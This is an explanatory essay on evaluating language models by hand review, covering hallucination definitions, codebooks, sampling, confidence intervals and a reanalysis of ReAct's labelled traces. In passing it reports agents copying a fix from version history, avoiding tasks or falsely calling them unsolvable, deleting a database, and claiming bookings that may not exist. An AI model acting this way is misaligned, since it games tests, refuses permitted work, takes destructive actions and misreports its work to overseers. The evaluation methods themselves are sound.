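# Reading Model Answers by Hand as Evaluation: Sampling, Rater Agreement and the Limits of Reasoning Traces

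## What hand review is and what it is used to show

In hand review, people evaluate a language model by reading its answers, or the records of its runs, and labeling what they find against stated criteria. AI companies use it to check products, government testing bodies use it to find out whether a test of a model worked as intended, and academics use it to study how often models make things up. Reading is slow, so a review usually covers a small number of answers. The people who assign the labels, called raters, may be the researchers themselves, specialists such as doctors or lawyers, or members of the public recruited online. Raters follow a set of written definitions and rules called a codebook.

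Much of the vocabulary comes from social science, where researchers have long labelled interviews and field notes in this way. They call the labels "codes" and the work "coding", which has nothing to do with programming.

### One answer, from prompt to count

In an invented example, a public library puts a chatbot on its website and gives the model a page of lending rules. The rules let members keep a book for 21 days and renew it twice, unless someone else has reserved it. A member writes that she borrowed a novel on 1 March and asks for the latest day she can return it. Her message and the page of rules form the prompt.

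Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Here the trace contains a calculation that the first loan lasts 21 days and two renewals add 42, for a total of 63 days, and that 63 days after 1 March is 3 May. The final answer is that the member can keep the novel until 3 May if nobody reserves it, and that the library will email her a reminder two days before each due date. The answer cites the lending page for both statements, but the page doesn't mention reminders.

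A transcript is the full record of a run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The transcript for the library question fills about a page. An agent, a model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a web browser, produces a much longer one. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, describes transcripts that each hold the equivalent of dozens of pages. Even a complete transcript can mislead readers about what happened outside it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

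Under the library's codebook, raters judge whether the reasoning is sound, meaning that every step follows from the prompt or an earlier step, and whether the answer contains a hallucination, meaning a statement that is false or that its cited source does not support. The first rater marks the reasoning sound and a hallucination present. The second agrees about the reasoning but marks no hallucination, because libraries commonly send reminders and the sentence is probably true. After discussing it, they add a rule that a statement about the library's services needs support in the cited page, however likely it is. Across fifty answers, their independent labels on hallucination match in 46. After settling the other four, they count six answers with a hallucination, or 12%.

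That figure depends on how "hallucination" is defined. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that researchers have reached no consensus on the term's meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to the choice of a reference for truth, which may be a supplied document or the world at large. *HAD* (2025), a work on detecting hallucinations automatically, accepts either reference and counts output that looks credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context the model received. The reminder sentence is a hallucination under this definition, but under a purely factual one the raters would have to check with the library before deciding.

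Other papers define hallucination differently. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) counts as a hallucination any unqualified statement that a competent human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified, and a missing citation is enough to make a statement unverified. Under that rule, even the correct date of 3 May would be a hallucination if the model had given it without citing the page. Kim and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors and put answers that openly admit doubt in a separate class, even when they are wrong. The same fifty answers could therefore yield several different rates, so a rate is close to useless without its definition.

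### Why people still read

Most evaluation of models is automatic. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its result is usually the share of tasks a model solved. When no simple program can score the answers, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores a model's answers. Both methods are much faster than human review.

A score shows whether a model solved a task but not how. The AI Security Institute points out that a pass rate gives the frequency of failure without the reason, which may be that the agent refused the task, mishandled a tool or ran into a bug in the test. Successes need the same scrutiny. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs a piece of software. The agent may have understood the fault or copied the finished repair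 from the project's version history. Sometimes the scoring is wrong. Anthropic describes a test that rejected the answer 96.12 because the scoring program expected 96.124991… instead. The company's rule is to distrust scores until someone has read some of the transcripts.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and that a model that succeeds by a shortcut may fail if the set-up changes slightly. This is their reply to the objection that results are what matter, even when the model reaches them by an unexpected route. Their argument is persuasive for agents with long tasks, but less so for the library's date question, where a wrong date is an error however the model reached it and a program could check most of the answers.

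The other reason to read answers by hand is to check LLM judges. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, warn that these judges inherit the faults of the models they grade. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators in its *Best Practice* (2026) to compare a judge's output with human judgements on a representative sample. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, add that the human raters should ideally not see the judge's labels or know what result the researchers hope for.

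This makes human labels the standard, though an imperfect one. Anthropic lists fatigue, patchy coverage and differences between readers among the weaknesses of manual reading. Raters' labels therefore also need checking, and the usual first step is to see whether two raters agree.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People cite hand review as evidence that a model's reasoning is sound, that a new system hallucinates less than an old one, or that a failure has a particular cause. Reading alone provides much of the evidence needed for the first claim, some of it for the second and little of it for the third.

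To judge whether the library trace is sound, a rater needs the lending page and a calendar. That check does not show whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that produced the answer of 3 May. For example, every step in the trace is correct, but none mentions reminders, so a rater who read only the trace would have passed an answer containing an invented promise about them.

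Showing that a new system hallucinates less requires comparing two rates. Suppose the library changes models and the raters now find three hallucinations in fifty answers, where they had found six. For a fair comparison, both models must answer the same or comparable questions, and the raters must apply one codebook to both, preferably without knowing which model wrote each answer. The codebook's definition of a hallucination can also skew the comparison. If it exempts hedged statements and the new model hedges more, the new model's rate will fall even if it gets no more facts right. With fifty answers from each model, the difference between six and three may also be due to chance.

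Hand review is overstretched when it is used to support claims about causes. Suppose the raters find hallucinations in four of the 20 long answers and two of the 30 short ones. The rates are 20% and 6.7%, which gives a risk ratio of 3. Kirgis and colleagues recommend ratios of this kind for relating a label to an outcome, but advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Hard questions might produce both long answers and hallucinations, in which case shortening the answers would not reduce hallucinations. The library could test this by asking the model the same fifty questions again with an instruction to answer in one sentence, and having the raters label the new answers under the same codebook.

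Hand review can also support a more modest claim, that a failure happens at all. For example, a few confirmed incidents are enough to show that a coding agent can delete a database. Kirgis and colleagues note that in such a case false alarms are easy to weed out by hand, and that the evaluator should worry most about incidents the search missed.

### Open coding: notes first, categories afterwards

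The library's raters started with a codebook, but a codebook is hard to write well before reading any answers. The usual solution is open coding, in which the reader first makes free notes on what seems wrong and later sorts them into categories. *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis* (2024) contrasts this with deductive coding, where the researcher applies a scheme fixed beforehand. It also points out that measures of agreement between raters are poorly suited to the open stage, since there may be no correct set of labels yet to agree on.

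*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a version of hand review for people who build products on language models. A reader who knows the subject, ideally one person with the final say, goes through records of real use and writes a note on each. Beginners should note the first failure they see in a record, because an early mistake often causes the later ones. The reader then groups similar notes, a step called axial coding. For the library, "promises a reminder the page does not mention" and "makes up a fee for late DVDs" might both go under unsupported claims about services, while "forgets that a reservation blocks renewal" would start a group for omitted conditions. Each group needs a definition that a second person could apply.

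People's criteria for grading answers change as they read, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Although people need criteria to grade answers, they discover those criteria through grading. The practitioners in the study sometimes went back and changed earlier grades.

A codebook by Dubois and colleagues shows the process on a real case. They wanted to know why agents were doing badly on a set of computer security tasks, and on reading some transcripts they noticed refusals. They narrowed the question to refusal and wrote four labels:

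- no refusal, for an agent that earnestly tries to solve the task;
- partial refusal, for one that balks but still makes meaningful progress;
- indirect refusal, for one that avoids the task without saying so;
- critical refusal, for one that persistently refuses and never attempts it.

On further reading, Dubois and colleagues found agents that gave up and declared the task unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this behavior.

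Researchers differ on how formal hand review should be. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of people repairing database queries with a model's help, began with open coding of six participants' transcripts, two from each of three education groups. The researchers refined the definitions on the remaining twelve, then consolidated the codebook in a final pass. Two of them coded every transcript independently and resolved disagreements by discussion instead of calculating an agreement figure. That is defensible when the aim is to describe how people work, but readers of a published failure rate would be unable to tell how much the labels depended on who assigned them.

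Once a codebook exists, a disputed label can mean that someone misapplied a rule or that the rule is bad. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test for telling which, designed for language models as labellers but also usable with people. The reviewer asks whether the written rule gives a clear enough basis for a label. If it does, the labeller made an error; if the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent, the codebook has a defect. By this test the library's second rater made a mistake, since the definition already covered statements that the cited source does not support. Under the paper's procedure, the library would also have been slower to add a rule, because reviewers revise the codebook only when the same problem recurs in a majority of the five to ten cases they typically review for an error pattern.

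### Exploratory and estimating review

Exploratory review, which includes open coding, means reading answers to discover what kinds of failure exist. Estimating review means reading a sample drawn by a known rule, such as random selection from all answers, to estimate how common something is. The two kinds of review call for different samples, even though their labels may look identical on a spreadsheet.

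A reader who is exploring looks for records likely to contain failures. Husain and Shankar suggest starting with a deliberately varied set of records and, after the first 30 notes, having an AI agent search the rest for likely examples of the failures found so far. The reader stops when new records no longer add or change any category of failure, with a pool of roughly 100 as a guide. The idea is much older than language models. In *Theoretical Sampling*, Glaser and Strauss described sociologists who collect and analyse data at the same time and use the emerging theory to decide where to look next. Similarly, Dubois and colleagues point readers of agent transcripts towards error messages and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

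Searching for answers that resemble known failures is a good way to find problems, but it cannot reliably measure how common they are. Suppose the library's chatbot has given 1,000 answers, of which 120, or 12%, contain a hallucination. The reviewer finds hallucinations in four of the first 30 answers, then searches for similar cases and reads another 70. Because the search works well, 42 of those contain one. In total, 46 of the 100 answers contain a hallucination, nearly four times the true rate. Reading more answers found this way would not fix the error, because answers that look like failures are more likely to be selected. Weighting cannot correct the figure afterwards either, because nobody knows each answer's chance of selection. A reviewer can deliberately over-represent a rare group, but only by recording the sampling rate and adjusting for it. Husain and Shankar end their procedure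 by counting the failures in each category. Those counts can help a team decide what to fix first, but they are not failure rates for the product.

Changes to the definitions are another reason to start again with new answers. Answers read early in an exploration were labeled under rules that the reader later changed, and the final rules fit those answers especially well because they were based on them. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want the final labels checked, whenever possible, on cases that weren't used to write the rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a similar separation when evaluators adjust prompts and settings: perhaps two to five items for free exploration, a larger set for tuning, and a final set that nobody looks at until the tuning is over. For the library, this means finishing the codebook on one batch of answers,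 then drawing a new batch by a fixed rule before calculating any percentages.

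## How to choose which answers to read

Every sampling rule starts from a list. The library numbers all the answers it wants to know about, for example every answer the chatbot gave in October. If the list leaves out some answers, such as those in conversations that members deleted, reading the listed answers won't show how common hallucinations were in the missing ones.

### Random and stratified samples

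In a simple random sample, every answer on the list has the same chance of selection. A random number generator picks 100 answers, and raters read all of them, including the long and tedious ones. Swapping a difficult answer for an easier one can bias the result, because difficult answers may fail more often. If raters read every selected answer, the share of bad answers in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole list, meaning it would be right on average over many samples.

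The drawback is that raters spend most of their time on good answers. If 4% of the answers are bad, 100 readings turn up about four to study. A stratified sample lets the reviewer read more of the interesting ones and still estimate the overall rate:

1. Divide the list into groups, using something already known about every answer, such as its length, language or topic.
2. Count the answers in each group.
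3. Draw a random sample within each group and have raters label it.
4. Multiply each group's rate by that group's share of the list, and add the results.

Suppose the library has 10,000 answers, and a program flags 500 of them because they mention a service that does not appear on the lending page. Raters read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged answers. They find a hallucination in 20 of the flagged ones and in one of the unflagged. That makes 21 bad answers in 100, but 21% is far too high as an overall rate, because flagged answers make up half of the sample and only 5% of the list. Weighting undoes the oversampling:

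0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.0% + 1.9% = 3.9%

The same calculation works with whole answers. Each flagged answer the raters read represents 10 on the list, and each unflagged one represents 190, so the estimate is 20 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 390 bad answers in 10,000.

Nearly half of that estimate comes from one failure among the unflagged answers. If the sample had missed it, the estimate would have been 2.0%, and a second such failure would have raised it to 5.8%. The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is about 1.9 percentage points. The unflagged group accounts for roughly 97% of the variance, which is the standard error squared. A simple random sample of 100 answers would have had about the same standard error, so the equal split gave the library 20 flagged failures to study but almost no extra precision about the overall rate.

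The library can get a more precise estimate by reading more of the unflagged answers. Under Neyman allocation, reviewers read a number from each group proportional to the group's size times the spread of its labels. Here that means about 16 flagged and 84 unflagged answers, which lowers the standard error to about 1.6 points. This requires a rough estimate of each group's rate, so reviewers usually read a small pilot sample first.

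*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters how readings are divided among groups. The study used exam questions with known answers, grouped a model's responses by how confident the model said it was, and simulated 5,000 audits. The model, GPT-5.5, had a true accuracy of 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every confidence group got the same number of readings and 2.46 when the readings were proportional to group size. Neyman allocation, given the true rates, reduced the error only to 2.41. A simple random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, so stratifying with equal numbers of readings was clearly worse than not stratifying. Models' stated confidence was often far too high, but this didn't harm the estimates, because the grouping variable only has to sort the answers, and the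 ones to read are then chosen at random within each group.

Equal groups make more sense when the aim is to compare the groups. *Beyond Factual QA* (Bhalerao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) had people rate 240 of 8,990 question-and-answer pairs that four systems had generated from videos offering advice and guidance. The sample had 15 pairs for each system in each of four languages. That is a reasonable way to compare the systems, but all 240 pairs came from 20 videos that reviewers had confirmed to be rich in guidance. The average rating therefore applies only to videos rich in guidance. Weighting cannot extend it to the other 100 videos, because their pairs had no chance of selection.

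### Targeted reading, complaints and whatever is at hand

In targeted reading, the reviewer picks a signal that may go with failure, sorts or filters the answers by it, and reads those at the top. The guide by Dubois and colleagues, who come from the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the model-testing organization METR and several other institutions, has a long list of signals. Where a test has already scored the transcripts, they suggest reading some from each score category, and especially:

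- extreme scores, and cases that barely passed or failed;
- tasks the model should have solved but did not;
- tasks whose score varied a lot between repeated attempts.

For agents, they also suggest reading transcripts that reached or nearly reached a limit on length or number of messages, since these may point to faulty tools or a badly designed task. An agent that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones is also worth checking. To cover more transcripts, a reader can look at only the start and end of some, or at about five turns on either side of an interesting moment.

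Dubois and colleagues also recommend oversampling rare but very important groups, such as mental health crises, which might make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. If the reviewer samples at random within that group, this is stratified sampling and the weights above apply. Most of the other signals are for exploratory review, which is not rigorous evidence by itself, according to the guide.

Targeted reading also tends to find what the reader already expects. Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few but missed refusals that were worded differently, and newer and older models refused in different ways. The guide therefore tells reviewers who use an automatic detector to read some of the transcripts it did not flag. For the same reason, hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, the longer guide that includes Husain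 and Shankar's advice, recommends keeping some randomly chosen records in every batch.

Answers can also be chosen deliberately for variety. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, chose 60 of 3,560 model-written interpretations of interview excerpts to cover both speakers, short and long excerpts, broken and complete sentences, and five models. Three people rated each interpretation. Choosing this way avoids a sample of 60 near-identical cases. But because the researchers did not choose at random, there are no selection rates from which to calculate weights.

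Complaint-driven review needs the least planning. The library collects the answers that members complained about, and raters check which complaints are justified. As hamel.dev points out, this misses problems that users don't report. A member who believes the invented promise of a reminder has no reason to complain until the book is overdue, and may then blame the post or the spam filter. Convenience samples, such as the first fifty answers of the day or those that colleagues saw in a demonstration, have a similar weakness. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to using them to approve LLM judges. In that practice, experts rate a convenient set of answers, and if the judge agrees with them often enough, it is then used without them.

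Such samples establish little about the error rate. If members complain about 200 of the 10,000 answers and raters confirm that 120 of those are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.2%, if all 9,800 unread answers are right, to 99.2%, if all of them are wrong. Choi and colleagues give the general formula for these limits. The lower limit is still useful, because knowing that at least 120 members received a false answer may be enough for the library to start fixing the cause.

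### Several answers to the same prompt

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so reviewers often collect several answers per prompt. Suppose the library asks five questions ten times each and has raters read all 50 answers. If the model misunderstands the rule about reservations, most of its ten answers to the question about reservations will be wrong for the same reason, and raters will learn very little from the tenth that they didn't learn from the first few.

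The design effect measures this loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work on surveys in 1965 and defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance under simple random sampling. With m answers to each prompt, it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)r

where r is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in the labels that lies between prompts. At r = 0, two answers to one prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts. At r = 1, every answer to a given prompt gets the same label. For the library, with m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 50 answers carry the information of 50 / 5.5, or about nine, independent ones. Asking each question a hundred times would hardly help, because a single prompt can never be worth more than 1/r independent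 answers, which is two in this case. Fifty different questions asked once each would be worth the full 50.

The value of r has to come from data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They found values of r between 0.59 and 0.95, with a median of 0.744, and about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. Treating all the runs as independent would have made the reported uncertainty for new problems of the same kind about half as large as it should be. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's uncertainty range by only 14%. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, r was only 0.258, but each prompt had 20 answers, so 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent answers.

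The correction is unnecessary when prompts rarely repeat. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that prompts rarely repeat on Arena, where people compare the answers of two models, and that allowing for repeats left the standard errors practically unchanged. The purpose of the estimate also matters. If it only needs to cover the library's five questions, differences between those questions no longer add sampling error. Zhou and colleagues found that, for a fixed set of problems, treating all runs as independent overstated the uncertainty by a factor of about two.

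### How many answers it takes to find a failure

If a failure occurs in a fraction f of answers, a randomly chosen answer is free of it with probability 1 − f, and n independently chosen answers are all free of it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A reviewer who reads n answers to discover failures therefore has a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of seeing this one at least once.

| Frequency of the failure | 30 answers | 100 answers | 300 answers |
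|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 60% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

A study can find no examples of a rare event because it ran too few trials. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes experiments in which tools failed at random at set rates. At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failure. The three lowest rates together produced 90 batches with no failures because there were too few trials, not because of anything the models did.

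The same formula shows how common a failure could be even if it never appears in the sample. To find the rate f at which a failure would still have a 5% chance of being absent from n answers, the reviewer solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If 100 randomly chosen answers contain no hallucination, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 50 it could be about 6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts. Evaluators who accept a 10% risk can replace the 3 with 2.3. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service that estimates counts from samples, uses this version to avoid reporting a range of zero to zero when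 a sample contains no match.

In these formulas, n is the number of independent answers. If the library found no hallucination in ten answers to each of five questions, and r were 0.5, it would have to use an n of nine, not 50. The exact formula would then give an upper limit of about 28% for the hallucination rate.

A sample with no harmful answers is also less reassuring if even a low rate of harmful answers would be worrying. Kaur compares two models, one of which produces harmful answers half as often as the other, and gives each 520 prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to produce no harmful answers. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of producing none are 59% and 77%, so a sample without any is very weak evidence of which model it came from.

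These figures can be used to test the practitioners' advice to read about 100 records and stop when nothing new appears. Someone who reads 100 random answers will almost certainly see a failure that affects one answer in twenty, and will probably see one that affects one in thirty, but will miss a 1% failure more than a third of the time. Finding every kind of failure is harder. If a product has ten unrelated kinds of failure, each in 2% of answers, the reader has an 87% chance of seeing any particular one but only a 24% chance of seeing all ten.

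Stopping when nothing new appears is less safe than it seems. If the last 20 answers contained no new kind of failure, up to about 14% of the remaining answers could still contain one. The share may be even higher, because the reader stops at the first such run, even if it occurred by luck.

In *Big Meaning*, Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong (2025) tested a common version of the rule, which lets researchers stop after at least 13 documents if the last three added nothing new. Three people wrote codes for Malaysian news articles about refugees. The stopping condition was met once in the randomly chosen articles and several times in a set selected with the help of a language model, but many new codes appeared after each of these points. Only the broad themes used to group the codes levelled off. Similarly, the library may soon have a stable list of general headings, such as unsupported claims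 about services, and still be far from having seen every way the chatbot goes wrong.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, had language models code agent transcripts in batches of 30 until new categories made up less than a fifth of the changes to the codebook for two batches in a row. On three sets of transcripts, the finished codebooks covered 74% to 91% of the failure types that human experts had listed. Two raters also checked 17 categories that the experts had not listed, judged all 17 to be real behaviors, and agreed that 14 were failures.

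The two studies differ on whether deliberate selection is better than random selection. In Flanders and colleagues' experiment, articles chosen with a language model yielded about twice as many distinct codes per page as random ones, although an earlier attempt with a cruder method did no better than random selection. Lu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing transcripts on one dataset, and none was consistently best. Random selection reached the stopping point soonest, but that may not be an advantage if the stopping point comes too early.

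I would therefore treat about 100 answers as a sensible minimum for a first list of things to fix.

A sample this small is far too small for finding a rare and serious failure, which needs a targeted search or a much larger automatic one. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) uses the stopping rule only to decide when to freeze its codebook. The researchers stopped revising it when a full batch of transcripts required no changes, but they did not claim that the data held nothing further.

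### An LLM judge for everything, people for a sample

In a two-stage design, an LLM judge labels all 10,000 of the library's answers, and people then label a random subsample. The difference between the two sets of labels in the subsample is used to correct the judge's overall figure.

Suppose the judge marks a hallucination in 8% of all the answers, and raters read a random sample of 200. The judge had marked 20 of those (10%), and the raters mark 26 (13%). The judge's rate was 3 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. The raters' 13% is probably a little high, because the judge happened to have marked a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

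Kim shows that this kind of estimate remains valid when the judge is poor, because the evaluator sets each answer's chance of a human reading and so knows it exactly. A poor judge costs precision instead. Let n* be the number of human readings that would give the desired precision without a judge, N the number of answers the judge labels, and n the number people read. R² is the squared correlation between human labels and the predictions of them based on the judge, from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one. Then, approximately,

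N / n* = 1 + (N / n − 1)(1 − R²)

With n* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.70, about 65 human readings are needed instead of 200. Adding more judge labels reduces that number by less and less, because n can never fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach when failures are rare. Suppose 5% of answers are bad, and a judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The judge agrees with people 94% of the time, but more than half of its flags are false alarms. Its R² is only about 0.33, so it can save at most a third of the human readings. Using its raw labels in the simple correction above would make the estimate less precise than the human sample alone, so the analyst must first convert them into calibrated predictions.

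Choi and colleagues found few savings in practice. They studied a related method that uses human labels only to measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, then uses those two rates to correct the judge's overall figure. Eight models judged one another's answers to exam questions, making 56 pairs of judge and answering model. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs, and in none on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as a plain random sample. GPT-5.5 answered about 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. These results are consistent with Kim's formula, whose example assumes a good judge, but they are a reason to measure the judge's accuracy before relying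 on it.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one item by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so the design effect applies to its repeated ratings as it does to repeated answers.

It can help to have people read more of the answers on which the judge is least reliable. In one of Kim's examples, the judge labels 500 answers of a kind it predicts well (R² = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts badly (R² = 0.3). In the best plan, people read 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. A plan that concentrates on the first kind needs 195 readings for the same precision. The gain over a uniform sampling rate is small, at most about 13% in the cases Kim examined. *Anytime-Valid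 Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) takes the idea further by varying the chance of a human check from item to item. In its simulations, three judges score 10,000 items, and the chance of a check averages 20% by design.

All of these plans depend on an R² from a pilot study, and a small or unrepresentative pilot can make the judge look better than it is. The evaluator would then assign too few human readings and miss the intended precision. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R².

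## What fifty hand-read answers can show

Once raters have labeled a sample, the reviewer has a count, such as three flawed answers in fifty, and must work out what it shows about the unread answers. Three papers from 2022 are useful for practicing this. They helped popularize prompts that make a model write out its reasoning, and in each case the researchers read some of the resulting traces by hand. The models are long out of date, so the findings are mainly of historical interest, but the same arithmetic applies today, and researchers still read answers in batches of fifty.

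### Two hundred runs of an early agent

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, compared two ways of prompting PaLM-540B, a Google language model. With chain of thought, the model reasoned in writing from what it had learned in training and then answered. With ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and actions, such as searching Wikipedia or looking up a phrase on a page. The questions came from the HotpotQA benchmark and required facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. A program accepted an answer only if it matched the reference answer exactly. On that measure, ReAct got 27.4% of the questions right and chain of thought got 29.4%.

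For each method, the researchers randomly drew 50 runs with right answers and 50 with wrong answers. They labeled all 200 by hand to find out how the methods differed.

| Label | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| *Among right answers* | | |
| Correct trace and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Hallucinated trace or facts | 6% | 14% |
| *Among wrong answers* | | |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search result error | 23% | not applicable |
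| Hallucinated trace or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right, but worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

Yao and colleagues concluded that hallucination was a serious problem for chain of thought. They reported that it was the main cause of chain of thought's wrong answers, and that its rate among right answers was "much higher" than ReAct's. The second finding is much weaker evidence than the first because the rates were 14% and 6%, which is seven traces and three in samples of fifty.

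### The range around a small count

A 95% interval shows how far a sample's rate may lie from the true one. The simplest formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of answers. For three flawed traces in 50, it gives −0.6% to 12.6%. A negative rate is impossible, and the formula is generally unreliable when counts are this small.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by working backwards. It takes each possible true rate in turn, computes how much samples would vary at that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The limits of the surviving range are

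[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ReAct's three flawed traces, p is 0.06 and n is 50, so the limits are (0.0984 ± 0.0762) / 1.0768, or 2% and 16%. For the seven flawed chain-of-thought traces, they are 7% and 26%.

Finding 28 hallucinated traces among 50 wrong answers gives a 95% interval of 42% to 69% for the true rate. Finding none in 50 gives an interval of 0% to 7%, close to the 6% upper limit from the rule of three.

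More reading narrows these ranges slowly. If a reviewer found the same 14% in 200 traces, the interval would run from 10% to 19%, about half as wide for four times the work. The formula assumes the answers are a random sample and independent.

### Three against seven

Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is too large for chance, so the overlap between the intervals for the right answers doesn't settle whether the methods differ. It is better to compare the methods directly with Fisher's exact test, which starts from the ten flawed traces among the 100 runs with right answers. If the method made no difference, those ten would be split between the methods as if someone had shuffled the 100 runs and dealt them into two piles of 50.

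In 15.9% of the possible deals, ReAct's pile receives three flawed traces or fewer. An equally lopsided result in the other direction is just as likely, so the p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two methods were identical, is about 0.32. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05, which would have required at least 11 flawed traces from chain of thought against ReAct's three.

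The sample was too small to tell whether the methods were equally good or one was better. A standard way of combining the two Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval for the difference that runs from 4 points in favor of chain of thought to 21 points in favor of ReAct.

A power calculation would have revealed this before anyone read a trace. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately

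n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the true rates are 6% and 14%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1768 / 0.0064, or about 217 answers per group. Fisher's test is slightly more conservative and would need about 240. With 50 per group, a study would detect the difference only about 27% of the time.

With 50 answers per group, a gap must be at least six flawed traces, or 12 points, to be statistically significant, so a study that detected a true gap of eight points would exaggerate it. It is therefore safer to calculate a new study's sample size from the smallest difference that would change a decision than from the gap seen in a small pilot.

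Among the wrong answers, the raters found 28 hallucinated traces for chain of thought and none for ReAct. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 4 in 100 billion. Fifty answers are enough to detect a difference this large, so any doubt about the result has to be about whether the raters labeled the traces correctly.

### What the labels left open

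The researchers read equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although both methods were wrong about 70% of the time. Weighting the two groups as in any stratified sample gives these overall rates:

- ReAct: 0.274 × 6% + 0.726 × 0% = 1.6%, or about 2%
- Chain of thought: 0.294 × 14% + 0.706 × 56% = 43.7%, or about 44%

Sampling error is too small to explain this gap. Even if ReAct hallucinated in 6% of its failures, its overall hallucination rate would be only about 6%, below chain of thought's interval of roughly 34% to 54%.

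The definitions are a bigger problem. In one of the paper's examples, a chain-of-thought trace dates Vanderbilt University to 1873 and Emory University to 1836, then concludes that Vanderbilt came first. The final answer is still Emory, which is right, and the paper lists the run as an example of a hallucinated trace. In another example, the trace gives Danny Green's birth year as 1987 and James Worthy's as 1961, then concludes that Green is older. This answer is wrong, and the paper lists the run under reasoning errors. Both traces make the same mistake in comparing dates, but it counted as hallucination when the answer was right and as a reasoning error when the answer was wrong. The figures of 2% and 44% therefore each combine two different things.

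If we apply the same definition to both methods and count every trace with a hallucination or a reasoning error as flawed, the overall rates are about 36% for ReAct and 55% for chain of thought. ReAct still does better, but by far less than a factor of twenty.

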